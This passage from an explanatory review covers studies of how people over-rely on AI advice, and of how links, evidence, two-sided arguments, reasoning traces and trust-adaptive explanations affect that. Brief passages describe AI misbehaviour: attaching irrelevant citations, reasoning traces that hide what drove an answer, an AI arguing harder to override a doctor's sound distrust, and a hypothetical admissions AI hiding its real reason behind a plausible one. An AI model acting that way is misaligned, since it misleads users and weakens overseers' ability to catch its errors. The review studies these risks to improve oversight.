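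Most participants (189 of 308) got this benefit without opening a link. When Theta was wrong, participants who opened one answered correctly 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had links but opened none. Most of those who opened a link still accepted the wrong answer. Participants chose whether to click, so part of the gap may reflect other differences between the two groups.

Some participants treated the links themselves as a sign of quality, and 29 wrote that they had rejected answers for lacking them. This shortcut did little harm here because the sources were real, relevant and mostly accurate. It would mislead people if an AI attached impressive but irrelevant references. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) cites studies in which users took citations and a fluent style as signs of accuracy. The 46 physicians described earlier also accepted more wrong advice when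 it came with a citation.

One way to get people to read the evidence is to put it on the same screen as the AI's answer. In *Show me the evidence*, also a chapter of Sun's thesis, 208 people saw an AI's verdict on each of eight claims, along with two documents they could open. Some also read an explanation of the verdict, and others read an explanation of why the AI was more or less certain. Participants then chose whether to use the verdict or do more research. Almost two-thirds opened both documents for every claim, and only three people opened none.

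Participants used 73% of the correct verdicts and 36% of the wrong ones, a much wider gap than in the used-car experiment. Neither kind of explanation made a significant difference. The evidence may explain the wider gap, but every group had it, so there was no group without it for comparison. The gap may also be wider because participants could choose to do more research, which is easier than committing to the opposite answer.

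Explanations reduced the share of participants who opened all the evidence, from 83% without an explanation to 55% and 57% in the groups that had one. A good summary can save readers time, but someone who reads only the summary cannot notice what it left out or got wrong. Another problem was that the researchers had removed the names of the documents' sources, and some participants judged reliability by whether a document contained statistics.

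Contradictions in an explanation can signal that an answer is wrong, and readers can check for them without consulting another source. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, one explanation included the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which is about half. People accepted 70% of wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself and 83% when it was consistent. In the 2023 experiment, contradictions were also the most common reason people gave for correctly rejecting ChatGPT's verdict.

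Only three explanations in the newer experiment contradicted themselves, and the questions they answered may have differed from the rest in other ways. No explanation for a correct answer contradicted itself, so it is unclear how often a contradiction would lead people to reject good advice. Contradictions would also become a less useful sign of error if better models made as many factual mistakes but explained them more consistently. Kim and colleagues suggest that designers highlight inconsistencies, since most readers either missed even the obvious ones or were not persuaded by them.

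### Arguments for both sides

If a language model can generate arguments for either answer, an interface can show both. In 2023, Si and colleagues replaced ChatGPT's verdict on a claim with its best arguments for and against the claim, shown side by side. Participants' accuracy rose from 35% to 56% on claims where the ordinary explanation was wrong, but fell from 87% to 73% on claims where it was right.

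Whether this trade is worthwhile depends on how often the AI is right. Showing both sides gains 21 points on the AI's mistakes and loses 14 points on its correct answers, so it pays only if

21 × (1 − P) > 14 × P

where P is the AI's accuracy. The two sides are equal at 60%. ChatGPT was right about 78% of the claims, so at these rates showing both sides would lower accuracy by about 6 points overall. Some of the benefit also came from ChatGPT's failures. When it was supposed to argue for the wrong side, it sometimes argued for the right one, and readers noticed that both paragraphs reached the same conclusion.

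In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tested the idea with an AI that was right half the time, a setting where arguments for both sides should do better. People with a high-school education judged the AI's answers to eight hard problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam, earning 25 cents for each correct judgement. Each of the five groups had 25 people, and all of them saw the AI's answer. The rates for wrong answers below are calculated from the published results.

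| Shown with the answer | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% | 54% |
| Arguments for the answer | 75% | 58% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% | 60% |
| The model's reasoning | 76% | 55% | 60% |
| A summary of the reasoning | 65% | 52% | 56% |

People who saw arguments for and against the model's answer accepted the fewest wrong answers. Palod and colleagues conclude that only this format improved people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, but their figures don't clearly show this. The gap between the acceptance rates for correct and wrong answers was 21 points both with this format and with the model's full reasoning, compared with 8 points for the answer alone. Each rate is based on about 100 judgements, so the difference between two gaps has a margin of error of roughly 19 points. Showing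 arguments for and against may still be the better choice where accepting a wrong answer does more harm than rejecting a correct one.

### Displayed reasoning

The "model's reasoning" in that experiment was a trace, the text that some language models generate step by step before they answer. Researchers have found that a trace can leave out what determined the answer, even though it looks like a record of how the model reached its conclusion. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show users summaries of the traces instead of the originals. Palod and colleagues' participants rated traces and summaries as the least helpful formats for understanding how the AI had reached its answer.

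A reasoning trace can still help if it lets people find a mistake. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) showed 50 people GPT-5 reasoning traces in six formats, including a plain series of steps, a plan followed by its execution, and a list of smaller problems solved in order. They inserted one error into each of 42 traces and asked participants to find it.

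Participants preferred the plans and the lists of smaller problems, but the plain steps helped them more in finding errors. With the formats they preferred, they also mistook correct reasoning for wrong more often, and they had high trust but little willingness to check. In the 2020 study with photographs of food, people also gave higher trust ratings to the explanation that helped them less.

Chatbot users can reject a wrong answer, but they can also point out the mistake and ask for another answer. *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) therefore measures both how often people correctly judge the AI's first answer and how often their feedback on a wrong answer leads to a correct one. Someone who senses that an answer is wrong without knowing why could do well on the first measure and badly on the second.

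### Explanations chosen by the user's current trust

Supporting arguments tend to increase reliance and counterarguments tend to reduce it, so an AI could offer whichever the user needs. *Adjust for Trust* tested this with the science questions and medical diagnoses described earlier. Without explanations, doctors accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low and 40% when it was higher.

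The researchers then had the AI support its advice only after a participant rated their trust at 4 or lower out of 10. In another group, the AI gave reasons it might be wrong only after a rating of 9 or 10. For example, it might recommend a diagnosis of bronchitis but mention another possibility. GPT-4o wrote both kinds of text in advance.

| | Supporting explanations at low trust | Counter-explanations at high trust |
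|---|---|---|
| Reduction in the targeted error | Under-reliance: 13% to 31% | Over-reliance: 10% to 23% |
| Reduction in total inappropriate reliance | 9% to 38% | 19% to 36% |
| Improvement in final accuracy | 10% to 19% | 8% to 20% |

The total is the sum of the over-reliance and under-reliance rates. Each range covers three combinations of task and AI, so the reported cut of up to 38% is the best of three results. It applies only to disagreements that followed a low trust rating. Showing explanations every time worked less well and made the doctors less accurate overall.

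Each group had only 20 doctors or 30 other participants, and a few very distrustful people could have made many of the low-trust decisions. When a supporting explanation appeared, participants also had to wait 15 seconds before deciding, so the extra time may have contributed to the effect. In a separate test, a forced 10-second pause without any explanation reduced over-reliance when trust was high. Telling distrustful users that the AI was thinking for longer did not help.

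The method would also be hard to use outside an experiment because it requires a trust rating after every problem, and recruiters and doctors would probably tire of giving one. The researchers tried to estimate trust from people's behaviour instead, but their estimates were not accurate enough.

A more basic concern is that the AI responds to the user's trust, whatever the quality of its advice. A doctor may distrust the AI because it performs poorly on that clinic's cases. If the AI then argues harder for its answers, it could talk the doctor out of a sound judgement. Anyone who uses this method should first check that the users' distrust is mistaken.

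### Checking the work of AI agents

An AI agent carries out a task, such as writing and running a program, instead of only recommending an answer. Its user may see a plan beforehand, a log of its actions and a finished product. Accepting a product with a hidden defect is a form of over-reliance, but the user has many more places to look for the defect than with a recommended answer.

In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people oversaw agents that wrote code. They ran tests and inspected the results, but missed defects that caused no visible failure because they never produced the one piece of evidence that would have revealed those defects. Some also misread the evidence they had. The share of defects they caught varied widely across tasks, but their confidence stayed about the same. A researcher who counted only their checks would have concluded that they were supervising the agents well.

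*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* cites a study in which experienced professional developers also took shortcuts. They treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. A fluent plan is persuasive for the same reason as any other fluent explanation, and developers read it before the agent has done anything that could contradict it.

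Some oversight therefore happens before the agent starts. Developers in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) drafted plans together with agents, restricted which software libraries the agents could use, and sometimes ran them in a sealed-off environment where mistakes could do little damage. Several still felt they had little control over what the agent did. These limits do not require people to spot every error, which is an advantage if explanations do not help them do so.

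A better record of an agent's actions may make its work easier to check afterwards. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) studied people reviewing the long traces of an agent that operates a computer. It suggests supplementing the usual list of actions with an overview organised around the outcome. The participants all worked for a large technology firm and had used agents before, so other users might find the same records harder to follow.

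### Advice with no agreed correct answer

People also ask language models whether to change jobs or how to settle a quarrel. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) point out in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* that over-reliance is harder to detect in such cases, although the consequences may be greater. Over-reliance, RAIR and RSR can be calculated only for questions with a known correct answer.

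Researchers can still ask whether the advice fits the person. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (Park, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2026) separates agreement with a decision from agreement with the reasons for it. Suppose a parent who values family above all has to choose between a promotion and more time with the children. One adviser recommends more time with the children because being present is a way of caring for them. Another recommends the same choice because it leaves the parent free for a bigger job later. A third recommends the promotion because the money will support the family.

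Park and colleagues gave 121 people a questionnaire about their values, then showed them eight dilemmas with advice from three AI advisers. Participants chose which adviser they would want to ask.

| Adviser | Share of choices |
|---|---|
| Shared the person's reasons but recommended the opposite decision | 40% |
| Shared both the decision and the reasons | 31% |
| Shared the decision but not the reasons | 29% |

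One explanation is that people wanted to hear an alternative expressed in terms they cared about. But the researchers inferred each person's preferred decision from the questionnaire, and may have got some wrong. A parent who values family might already have favoured the promotion, in which case the first adviser agreed with both the parent's decision and reasons.

The preference also weakened when participants imagined using the advisers for new tasks, such as answering a hostile comment or screening job applicants. No adviser was a clear favourite for these tasks, and participants rejected all of them more often as the AI's role grew. They did so in 12% of cases when the AI would only give advice, 27% when it would draft a message for them to review, and 38% when it would act for them. These choices were hypothetical, so they measure willingness to use an AI rather than reliance on it.

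The distinction between decisions and reasons matters for admissions too. An officer and an AI might both recommend admitting an applicant, the officer because her marks have improved and the AI because her family could donate to the college. If the AI were judged by how often it agreed with the officer, it would seem like a good adviser until someone applied whose marks had improved but whose family couldn't donate. The officer would have grounds to stop using the AI if its explanation revealed the real reason, but would have no warning if it cited the applicant's marks instead because that sounded better.

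For such decisions, researchers could ask people what they would choose and why before showing them the advice, then ask again afterwards and some months later. A person who changed their mind and still endorses the new decision may have learned something from the AI, while one who regrets the change or cannot explain it may have been persuaded by the writing. These answers would not prove that the decision was right, and people may come to defend whatever they chose.
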